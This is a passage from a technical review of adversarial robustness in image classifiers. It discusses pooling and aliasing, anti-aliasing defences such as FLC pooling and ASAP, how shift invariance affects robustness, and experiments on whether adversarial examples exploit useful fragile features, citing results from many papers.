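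If kinks caused instability, pooling without them should be more stable. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* by training ResNet-50 networks with three kinds of pooling in an early layer and measuring their accuracy on test images with random noise. Nearest-neighbour pooling keeps the response at one fixed position in each patch, so it has no kinks.

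| Dataset | Max | Nearest-neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Caltech-101 objects | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling beat both max pooling and nearest-neighbour pooling on all five datasets, while nearest-neighbour pooling beat max pooling on only two. Average pooling's advantage seems to come from the averaging rather than from having no kinks. Averaging k responses divides the variance of independent noise by k, whereas the maximum tends to select responses that the noise has pushed upwards.

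Averaging helps less against an attacker. Kim and colleagues prove that an L2 change can move the average of k responses by at most 1/√k of its length, so pooling over 2 × 2 patches halves the largest shift an attacker can cause. As with the edge between two patches of pixels, averaging doesn't reduce the shift if the attacker can change every response by the full ε.

*The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret, 2022) describes a test on a CIFAR-10 network in which four max pooling layers were replaced with filters followed by a step that sets negative responses to zero. Two of the three replacement networks were less accurate under attack than the original. The third matched it but needed more than twice as many weights. This is only weak evidence against the idea that max pooling is especially unstable, because the attack took a single gradient step and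 the replacements also had kinks, at zero.

### A false gradient from a flat row

Keeping only every S-th response cannot make a change larger either. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016) gives the same limit for this as for taking a maximum. The harm comes from aliasing, which can make a faint, fine pattern look like a broad feature of the image.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate this with a system that measures how brightness changes from left to right. The core of their example fits in one row of pixels. Start with a flat grey row in which every pixel is 0.5, and add a pattern that alternates between −ε and +ε:

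0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε, 0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε, …

The responses of the difference filter are

+2ε, −2ε, +2ε, −2ε, …

A stride of 2 keeps only the responses at odd positions:

+2ε, +2ε, …

A row that gets steadily brighter would produce these same responses. With ε at 8/255, the false gradient is 0.063 per pixel, which would take a row from black to white in 16 pixels, but the actual row is flat apart from a faint ripple. Averaging each response with its neighbour before discarding any gives (2ε − 2ε)/2 = 0, which removes the false gradient. A real gradient survives the averaging because neighbouring responses to it have the same sign.

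Discarding responses can in this way turn a robust feature into a fragile one. Suppose rows of 32 pixels brighten by 0.01 per pixel in pictures of cats and darken by 0.01 per pixel in pictures of dogs. The feature is the average response of the filter along the row. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change it as follows:

| Responses averaged | Cat before the attack | Cat after the worst attack |
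|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Every second one | 0.010 | −0.053 |
| Every second one, after averaging neighbours | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The full sum of responses is (second pixel − first) + (third − second) + …, which cancels to the last pixel minus the first. The attacker can change that difference by only 0.063, an average of 0.002 per response. At a stride of 2, no two of the remaining responses share a pixel, so nothing cancels and the attacker can lower each one by 0.063.

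A stride of 1 does not always prevent this. If the network sets negative responses to zero before averaging, the responses become +2ε, 0, +2ε, 0, and their average is ε instead of 0. Blurring after the negative responses are set to zero would not bring the average back to 0.

### Anti-aliasing as a defence

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba therefore changed every part of the network that can cause aliasing:

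- They blurred the responses before every step that discards some of them.
- In max pooling, they blurred both before and after taking the maximum.
- Where the network sets negative responses to zero, they first doubled the resolution, then blurred and shrank the result. A polynomial of degree 4 closely approximates this step, and it can raise the highest frequency in a signal at most fourfold, which told them how much blurring they needed.
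- They also raised all the responses of a filter by the same amount whenever more than 40% of them would otherwise become zero.

They tested a ResNet-50 and a smaller network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs 64 pixels square. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with three L∞ budgets:

| Network | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
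|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur on the input image only | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
| Adversarially trained, first two of five blocks anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% |

Anti-aliasing helped a great deal at 2/255 but little at the usual budget of 8/255. The same pattern appeared on TinyImageNet, but accuracy without an attack fell more there, from 66.6% to 48.5%. Accuracy at 2/255 rose from 4.0% to 21.8%, while accuracy at 8/255 was only 0.3%.

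Aliasing may not explain the whole gain. On ResNet-50, the blurs did much worse alone than when combined with the upward shift of responses. For at least 60% of a filter's responses, the shift only adds a constant, so it also makes the network closer to linear, which could affect robustness in other ways.

Combining anti-aliasing with adversarial training helped against L2 attacks. At the largest L2 budget, PGD left the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 26.3% accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 47.1% when its first two blocks were also anti-aliased. The training had used L∞ attacks, so anti-aliasing seems to have extended its benefit to L2 attacks. But the anti-aliased network's accuracy fell surprisingly slowly, from 55.0% at the smallest L2 budget to 47.1% at the largest, which was four times as large. This can mean that the network is robust or that the search is missing adversarial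 examples. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba used only gradient attacks, arguing that their changes are fully differentiable and so cannot hide the gradient. A differentiable network can still have gradients that misdirect the search, so a test with other kinds of attack would have been more convincing.

A network can also discard fewer responses. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reduced the strides of several common networks, which left more responses to average just before the final classification. With adversarial training, the modified networks were more accurate both with and without an attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to averaging over independent random disturbances, but an attacker's disturbances are not independent, so the reason for the improvement remains uncertain.

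### FrequencyLowCut pooling

A short blur weakens fine patterns without removing them all. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) introduces FLC pooling, which splits a grid of responses into waves, deletes every wave too fine for a grid of half the width and height, and rebuilds the grid at that size. On the flat grey row above, it would delete the alternating pattern and leave 0.5 everywhere.

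With standard training, FLC pooling made little difference to robustness. Under PGD with a budget of only 1/255, a PreAct-ResNet-18 (a variant of ResNet-18) classified 7.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with ordinary downsampling and 10.0% with FLC pooling. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that removing aliasing alone is not enough for robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's much larger gain at 2/255 probably came mostly from their other changes, since FLC pooling replaces only the step that discards responses.

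FLC pooling helped far more when combined with a low-compute form of adversarial training that alters each training image with a single gradient step. This training often fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the one-step attack but has no defence against stronger ones. The next table gives results for PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after such training, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack, in the last column, is a standard set of attacks, including one that does not use gradients.

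| Downsampling | No attack | One-step attack | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, training stopped early | 82.9% | 61.7% | 11.8% | 3.8% |
| Blur before discarding | 86.2% | 78.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| FLC pooling | 84.8% | 58.3% | 38.4% | 36.7% |

This is good evidence because the attacks were strong. PGD used ten random starts for each image, and AutoAttack lowered the result for FLC pooling by less than two points. The attack patterns against the ordinary network consisted mostly of fine detail, while those against the network with FLC pooling altered the broad structure of the image.

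Most of the improvement seems to come from preventing catastrophic overfitting, though. On CIFAR-100, where the ordinary network did not overfit in this way, FLC pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 11.1% to 15.4%.

### ASAP, the successor

Cutting off the fine waves abruptly leaves ripples beside sharp edges in the smaller image. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) reduce these ripples by fading the waves out towards the cutoff. They call the method ASAP, for aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling.

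Their ImageNet results show how much attack strength matters. All three networks in the table are ResNet-50s with standard training, and the attack budget is only 1/255. The stronger attack is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Downsampling | No attack | One-step attack | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 36.0% | 0.07% |
| FLC pooling | 77.1% | 59.1% | 0.53% |
| ASAP | 77.1% | 57.7% | 0.67% |

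Under APGD, all three networks fail on more than 99% of images, although both methods would look like substantial defences if tested only with the one-step attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's one-step results, where anti-aliasing often beat adversarial training under L2 budgets, are therefore weak evidence of how well a network would resist a determined attacker.

ASAP did help with image damage that was not designed to fool the network. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 40.8% to 50.8% on ImageNet photographs altered by noise, blur, simulated weather and similar effects.

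In one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ASAP again gave the clearest gains where ordinary networks sometimes failed. Across three training runs, an ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 21.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points. ASAP raised the average to 32.7% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.6 points. The ordinary PreAct-ResNet-18 was stable in these experiments and reached 32.5%, which ASAP raised only to 33.2%.

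### When shift invariance reduces robustness

Anti-aliasing makes a network less sensitive to shifts, and in these experiments it often made the network more robust too. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows that insensitivity to shifts can also make a network less robust. Its simplest example has two images on a grey background with the value 0. One has a single white pixel with the value +1, and the other has a single black pixel with the value −1 in the same place.

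A linear classifier can tell the two images apart using only the dot's pixel. The margin is then 2, the full distance between the images. The boundary lies halfway between them, so an attacker must change the image by an L2 distance of 1, which erases the dot.

Now suppose the classifier must give the right label after every cyclic shift, wherever the dot ends up. If the weights are w₁ to w_d, one for each of the d pixels, a white dot at position i gets the score wᵢ and a black dot there gets −wᵢ. The lowest score for a white dot is the smallest weight, and the highest score for a black dot is minus the smallest weight. When the list of weights has length 1, as it must for scores to measure distance, the margin is

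2 × (smallest weight)

The squares of the d weights add up to 1, so the smallest weight is at most 1/√d, which it reaches when all the weights are equal. The largest possible margin is therefore 2/√d. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784 and this maximum is 2/28, or about 0.071.

With equal weights, the classifier's output depends only on the total brightness of the image. Lowering every pixel by 1/784 cancels the white dot's contribution and moves the image to the boundary. This change has an L2 length of only 0.036. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, each pixel changes by about a sixth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

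Singla and colleagues prove that some neural networks behave in the same way. They analysed infinitely wide two-layer networks. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, kept the margin of 2, while a convolutional network that averages its responses over all positions had a margin of 2/√d. Real trained networks came close to both predictions.

But much of the lost margin is due to averaging rather than to shift invariance itself. A classifier can instead add the largest pixel value to the smallest and check the sign. The sum is +1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one, wherever the dot is. The smallest change that reaches the boundary lowers the white dot to 0.5 and some other pixel to −0.5. This change has length 0.71, whatever the size of the image. No classifier that ignores the dot's position can do better for both labels, because a white dot in one place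 and a black dot in another are only 1.41 apart.

| Feature | Unaffected by shifts | L2 change needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the dot's original pixel | No | 1 |
| Sum of all 784 pixels | Yes | 0.036 |
| Largest pixel plus smallest pixel | Yes | 0.71 |

### Experiments on shift invariance

Singla and colleagues then varied shift invariance in networks trained on handwritten digits from MNIST. Each network had one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the whole image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, which makes the network fully connected. Padding each edge with pixels from the opposite edge lets the filter fit in more positions, and the network averages the responses.

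| Border width | Same label after a random shift |
|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 18% |
| 16 pixels | 30% |
| 20 pixels | 38% |
| 24 pixels | 71% |
| 28 pixels | 98% |

The networks that were more consistent under shifts were less accurate under PGD attacks, with both L2 and L∞ budgets. The attacks took only ten steps from one random starting point, so they may have missed adversarial examples. The wider borders also increased the number of positions the network averaged over, so the experiment does not separate the effect of averaging from that of shift invariance.

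Larger networks showed a similar association. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, gave the same label to two shifted versions of an image 78% of the time. The other convolutional networks did so more than 85% of the time and were less robust. Vision transformers were also less consistent and more robust than the ResNets in the comparison. This is weaker evidence than the MNIST experiment because these networks differ in many other ways.

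Artificial data showed that shift invariance need not reduce robustness. Singla and colleagues built two kinds of dataset from signals of 2,000 numbers. In one, each class consisted of n random signals at right angles to each other. In the other, the signals were sine and cosine waves, and the classifier had to separate odd frequencies from even ones. They measured the average L2 change needed to fool a fully connected network and a shift-invariant convolutional one:

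| Data | n | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random signals | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

The convolutional network was two to three times easier to fool on the random signals, but two to three times harder to fool on the waves. Shifting a random signal produces a new signal unlike the others, and the shifted copies together can spread over all 2,000 dimensions. The network has to give every copy the same label, which can leave less distance between the classes. Shifting a wave produces only a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, both of which are already in the class.

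A further test suggested that the margin matters more than the number of dimensions. Singla and colleagues added a component shared by all signals of a class, which kept the classes apart however many signals there were. Increasing n from 50 to 200 reduced the change needed to fool a fully connected network from 0.106 to 0.060 without the shared component, but only from 0.181 to 0.170 with the largest one.

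### Why both results can hold

A change to a network can affect its stability under shifts and its stability under pixel changes differently. The anti-aliasing methods remove fine patterns before they can turn into false broad ones. The attack on the dot classifier uses the broadest pattern possible, a uniform darkening of the whole image. A blur whose weights add up to 1 leaves that pattern unchanged, and so does FLC pooling, so anti-aliasing doesn't protect against this attack.

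Singla and colleagues' fully shift-invariant networks used a stride of 1 and discarded no responses before the final average, so aliasing from skipped positions cannot explain their loss of robustness. Making the networks shift-invariant instead changed which images had to share a label and how the networks combined their responses.

FLC pooling can improve both kinds of stability, though by very different amounts. In PreAct-ResNet-18 networks with standard training on CIFAR-10, it raised consistency under shifts from 86.5% to 94.5%, but raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 by less than three percentage points.

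## Whether fragile features carry real information about the label

An adversarial example may exploit a pattern that helps predict the label on new images, or a fault in one trained network, such as a large weight on some quirk of the training set. Engstrom and colleagues explain that if all adversarial examples came from faults, better training with less overfitting might be enough to get rid of them. But if some come from useful patterns, even a network without faults would be vulnerable, because it would still gain accuracy by using those patterns.

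The experiments on this dispute provide evidence about whether useful fragile features exist in real photographs, how many adversarial examples exploit them, and how much they help a classifier on ordinary images. A result can settle the first question without settling the other two.

### Learning from wrong labels

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which ran as follows on CIFAR-10:

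1. They trained a standard ResNet-50.
2. For each training image they chose a target label t, then ran 100 steps of PGD to make the ResNet-50 give the image that label. The L2 budget was 0.5.
3. They stored the altered image with the label t. A photograph of a cat, with changes too faint to notice, might now have the label "ship".
4. They trained a new network in the ordinary way on the altered images alone.
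5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

If the changes only exploited faults, the new network should do no better than guessing on ordinary test images. Suppose the ResNet-50 relied heavily on a feature that is unrelated to the label in ordinary images. PGD would raise or lower that feature to produce the target label, and the new network would learn to rely on it too.

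Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. Random targets gave every label the same chance, including the true one, so what a person sees in the picture was unrelated to its new label. Fixed targets moved each class to the next one in the list, so that every bird became a "cat", every cat a "deer" and every truck, the last class, an "airplane". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine groups of animals, with an L2 budget of 3. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images:

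| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it includes are dogs. Unless the test set was rebalanced, a network that always predicted "dog" would score 58%, although the altered training sets would not train it to do so.

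The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected in the same style as CIFAR-10. They scored 55% after training with random targets and 44% with fixed ones, so they had not merely adapted to the original test images.

### Why fixed targets are the stronger test

With random targets, the robust features in a picture are unrelated to its new label. With fixed targets, these features predict the new label perfectly, but a classifier that relies on them gives the wrong answer on the test.

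In the training set, every photograph that looked like a cat to a person had the label "deer". The photographs labeled "cat" showed birds, which PGD had altered to add the fragile features of cats. A new network trained on this set would therefore call an ordinary photograph of a cat a deer if it relied on robust features, and a cat if it relied on fragile ones. Each correct answer is a case where the fragile features outweighed the robust ones.

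Ilyas and colleagues scored the new network against both answers. As a control, they repeated the experiment using an adversarially trained network to guide the changes. Changes of this size usually don't alter that network's predictions, so PGD has few fragile features to exploit.

| Network that guided the changes | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
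| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

In the control, the new network mostly learned the shifted labels, as anyone looking at the pictures would. When the standard network guided the changes, the new network gave the true label nearly three times as often as the shifted one. This is strong evidence that CIFAR-10 contains useful fragile features, but it doesn't establish how many adversarial examples depend on them.

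*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a more extreme version, in which the training set contained no photographs of cats. The trained network could still recognise ordinary cats, apparently from the traces that the attack had left on pictures of other things. It failed on ordinary frogs. The attack had turned cats into "frogs", so removing the cats also removed the source of frog traces. The network tended to call a frog a truck, the class into which the attack had turned frogs, so it seems to have relied on what frogs look like when the fragile features were missing.

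### Transfer between architectures

If different networks learn the same fragile features, an attack on one should often work on another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-target set and measuring their accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 fooled a standard classifier of each architecture. The architectures that reached higher accuracy after training on the altered images were also easier to fool. The pattern held when they counted an attack as successful only if the second classifier gave the exact target label, a check that Nakkiran had suggested.

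Five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 in any important way might score high on both measures. Still, the result fits the idea of shared features better than that of separate faults, which would have no obvious reason to coincide.

### Leakage from robust features

The random-target result has a weakness. PGD can't reverse a robust feature, but it can nudge one, and when the labels are otherwise random a nudge may be enough to learn from. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can move it by 0.1. Under random targets there are four equally common cases:

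| Picture | New label | Feature after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.9 |
| Dog | Cat | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1.1 |

The feature averages 0.1 on images labelled "cat" and −0.1 on images labelled "dog". In the simplest training objective, any feature positively correlated with the label gets a positive weight, and a classifier with a positive weight on this feature labels every ordinary cat and dog correctly. It would have learned this from a robust feature. Under fixed targets, only the two middle rows occur, so the feature is 0.9 on every image labelled "dog" and −0.9 on every image labelled "cat". It therefore gets a negative weight, and the classifier mislabels every ordinary picture.

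Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training a new linear classifier on the altered images, using only the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one per label. The new classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with fixed targets, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

Goh gives the first figure as 23.5% "out of 88%", but 88% is the Restricted ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. Above the 10% expected from guessing, that share is 13.5 points out of 53.3, or about a quarter. Goh calls the 23.5% figure a weak lower bound, since a deep robust network might find more leakage. The measurement shows that leaked information was available to a classifier, but not that the deep networks used it. Goh also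 checked robustness only up to an L2 distance of 0.25, half the budget used to alter the images, so some of these features may not be fully robust at the larger distance.

In the control by Ilyas and colleagues, an adversarially trained network guided the changes towards random targets. The new network still scored 25.2%, probably because of similar leakage.

Goh considers the random-target result an unreliable measure of fragile features and the fixed-target result much sounder. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and reply that they designed the fixed-target set partly to rule out leakage.

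### Copying the first network

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the altered pixels may not be needed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which it had 63.1% accuracy on the test images. Wallace then used this network to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18, trained on these unaltered images with the first network's wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

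The wrong labels reflect what the first network has learned. If it calls a horse in a meadow a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a second network trained on that label can learn the same association. Wallace calls this a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. Wallace also had a classifier of handwritten digits label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labeled "8", and trained a new network on those pictures and labels. The new network classified real handwritten digits with 91% accuracy without having been trained on any.

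Engstrom and colleagues accept the description but not the conclusion. Their experiment worked across different architectures, so the second network can't have copied the first one's weights. It must have learned the same features, and it would have done badly on the test if those features had been useless on new images.

That reply holds for accuracy on new images, which is what they measured, but not for accuracy on the original training images, as another of Wallace's examples shows. Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network to fit them all, and trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network labelled 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Because the labels were random, it had recovered part of what the first network had memorised. On new points with random labels, both networks would be right half the time.

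Later theory supports the view that the experiment works by copying. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* analyses a network with one hidden layer, trained on mutually orthogonal images, and finds that even changes to a few pixels contain enough information about the target class to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* removes the restriction on the data and proves that a wide two-layer network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples gives the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled ordinary images.

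When a copy does well on images neither network has seen, as the CIFAR-10 copies did, that is a sign that the data contain useful patterns. Successful copying alone does not show this, because the second theorem holds for any data distribution, including data like Wallace's random points.

### Changes that fool only one network

Nakkiran set out to build adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Ordinary PGD may add such features as a side effect. For example, if airplanes usually appear against a blue sky, the quickest way to get a dog classified as an airplane may include making the picture bluer, which would affect other networks too.

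To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and changed what the search minimises. For an image x with true label y and target t, it looks for a change that makes this total small:

(error of the attacked network on label t) + (average error of the ten others on label y)

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct label. Nakkiran tested the result on a newly trained network that was not used in the search, and repeated the fixed-target experiment with the new images. The budgets were 8/255 in L∞ and 2.5 in L2.

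| Changes | Attack succeeds | Attack transfers | New network: true labels | New network: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's changes almost always fooled the network they were designed to fool, but almost never fooled the new network. A network trained on the altered photographs learned the shifted labels, as it would have from unaltered photographs with those labels, so its accuracy on the true labels fell to 2.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The second term in the search may also have strengthened the fragile features of the true class, which would have pushed the new network further towards the shifted labels.

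So adversarial examples that exploit only faults also exist for nearly every image, within the same perturbation budget. A single photograph can have both kinds nearby, and which one an attacker finds depends on the search.

Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never claimed otherwise. They also took the result as support for their account of transfer, because the changes that did not transfer were also the ones models learned nothing from. When they added Nakkiran's set to their comparison of learning and transfer, it fell on the same trend line.

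Their reply is less secure where they argue that if PGD added only a little useful information, a new network would mostly follow the robust features, whereas theirs mostly followed the fragile ones, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's L∞ experiment with ordinary PGD, the new network did mostly follow the robust features, by 40.4% to 23.7%. In L2 the two were close, even though the budget was five times as large as theirs. The experiments differed in architecture and in the number of PGD steps, among other things. The new network must still have learned something from the fragile features to reach 23.7% accuracy, because robust features alone would have led it to the shifted labels. But the balance between the two kinds varies too much with the set-up to measure how much networks rely on fragile features in general.

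In 2026, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiments with random and fixed targets, along with Nakkiran's, and got broadly the same results. They also tested both kinds of adversarial example by applying the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Nakkiran's examples kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct label. The faults behind Nakkiran's examples seem to be confined to a small region around one exact image, while useful fragile features survive these changes as the rest of the picture does.

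One estimate of how often attacks exploit faults, and how often they exploit features of the data, is based on whether the attacks also change other networks' answers. On CIFAR-10, many of the successful attacks limited to very small changes exploited faults. Above a certain limit, most attacks relied on features of the data. Faults evidently take smaller changes to exploit, but PGD tends to exploit useful features once the limit is high enough.

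### Fragility from wrong labels alone

Nakkiran's black and white squares, described earlier, contain no fragile pattern for a network to learn. Changes of 0.01 per pixel still fooled the network that had memorised the wrong labels, even though a classifier using average brightness would withstand changes of 0.9.

This is odd given the distances involved. For images of 3,072 values, a black image and a white one are about 111 apart in L2, while two black images typically differ by about 4.5, all of it noise. A change of 0.01 in every pixel has a length of only 0.55. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to classify as white some 500 black images scattered among thousands of others, so its output had to change somewhere within those gaps of 4.5. According to Nakkiran, this forces the output to change steeply in response to small differences. The attack then exploits that steepness near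 almost every new image, though most new images are far from any mislabelled one.

Both the pixel noise and the wrong labels are essential. Without pixel noise, all black images would be identical, and no network could give some of them a different answer. Engstrom and colleagues call the squares a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause vulnerability. They also argue that the example supports their own view that the dataset matters as well as the training method, because standard networks trained on the squares without wrong labels or overfitting did not become fragile. The squares do not show how much of a CIFAR-10 network's fragility comes from overfitting.

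### Fragile features outside supervised learning

So far, "useful" has meant useful for predicting labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that this is too easy a test. A real feature of an image, in their view, should also help a network that learns in other ways. They compared ordinary supervised learning, in which the network trains on labels, with three tasks that need no labels:

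- In contrastive learning, the network learns to recognise that two altered versions of a picture come from the same original.
- In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches.
- In diffusion, it removes noise that the researchers have added.

Li and colleagues used a dataset related to the mislabelled adversarial examples and also designed by Ilyas and colleagues. Each image in it is a random picture, altered slightly until its last-layer features in a standard network resemble those of a second picture, and it gets the second picture's label. In the original study, a network trained on these images scored 87.7% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test. A matching dataset made with an adversarially trained network provides the robust features for comparison.

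After each kind of training, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the features the network had learned. They report its accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy after the same training on ordinary photographs. On TinyImageNet, fragile features reached 0.645 with supervised learning, 0.141 with diffusion and only 0.074 with contrastive learning. Robust features reached 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775. Li and colleagues then take each kind of feature's worst result over the four tasks as its overall score:

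| Dataset | Robust features | Fragile features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

(The last figure should be no higher than 0.074, the contrastive result in the same table of their paper.)

They also made fragile features by attacking networks trained on the other three tasks. These datasets, which start from random noise, gave the following accuracies on CIFAR-10:

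| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set worked best for the task it came from, though the margin was tiny for the masked network. Adversarial examples also transferred easily between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network all trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a label.

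The results limit how general fragile features are, and suggest that transfer depends on the networks having learned the same task, not just on the data. But they don't show that the features are unrelated to the label. In the altered images, the label matches only the faint changes, while everything a person can see comes from another picture chosen at random. Training without labels gives the faint changes no special weight. Filling in a missing patch requires information from the visible picture, and contrastive training adds strong crops and colour changes that may wipe out a faint pattern. One would therefore expect low scores from such training even if the pattern predicts the label well.

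The scores are also further from zero than the title suggests. On CIFAR-10, fragile features scored 0.433 with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues elsewhere give a contrastive network's accuracy on ordinary images as 78.5%. If that is the right baseline, 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, well above chance. The comparison with a backdoor is also flawed. A backdoor's planted mark is absent from ordinary photographs, so it can't help a network classify them, but networks trained on fragile features do classify ordinary photographs correctly.

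### Biomedical images

In 2026, Mouton and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images, including tissue samples, chest X-rays and ultrasound scans. They used 100 steps of PGD within 4/255 to alter every training image that a standard network had classified correctly, then trained a new network on the altered images. All accuracies are averages over the classes, so a common diagnosis can't inflate them.

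The new networks beat guessing on all five sets. They scored 59.24% on the tissue images of PathMNIST, where guessing scores 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, where guessing scores 50%. Raising the budget to 8/255 improved some results and worsened others but did not change the overall result.

The study extends the finding to images very unlike the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. But it used only random targets, so Goh's objection applies in full, and some of the accuracy may come from robust features that PGD changed slightly. A fixed-target version would settle whether it does, and would be easy to run on PneumoniaMNIST, where it only means swapping the two labels.

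Mouton and colleagues estimated how much fragile features contribute to accuracy when robust ones are available. Their adversarially trained networks, which should make little use of fragile features, were 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than standard ones. On OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.90% to 72.60%. Some of this loss may occur because adversarial training is harder to do well, so it is only a rough estimate of the fragile features' contribution.

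The usefulness of fragile features depends on the images staying unaltered. Blur, noise and similar damage to the test images reduced the accuracy of networks trained only on fragile features to slightly above chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Under adversarial attack, these networks classified almost no images correctly.

### Helping and misleading on ordinary photographs

Usefulness is an average, so a useful fragile feature can still point to the wrong label on many individual images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases on unaltered photographs. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 1, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet:

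| Result | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both networks right | 66.1% |
| Only the standard network right | 10.0% |
| Only the robust network right | 4.3% |
| Both wrong | 19.6% |

If fragile features cause the disagreements, they help on about 10% of images and mislead on about 4%, a net gain of nearly 6 points. In a comparison with a robust network trained at a budget of 3, the shares were 16.9% and 3.6%, a net gain of 13.3 points, but a stricter budget also lowers the robust network's accuracy for other reasons.

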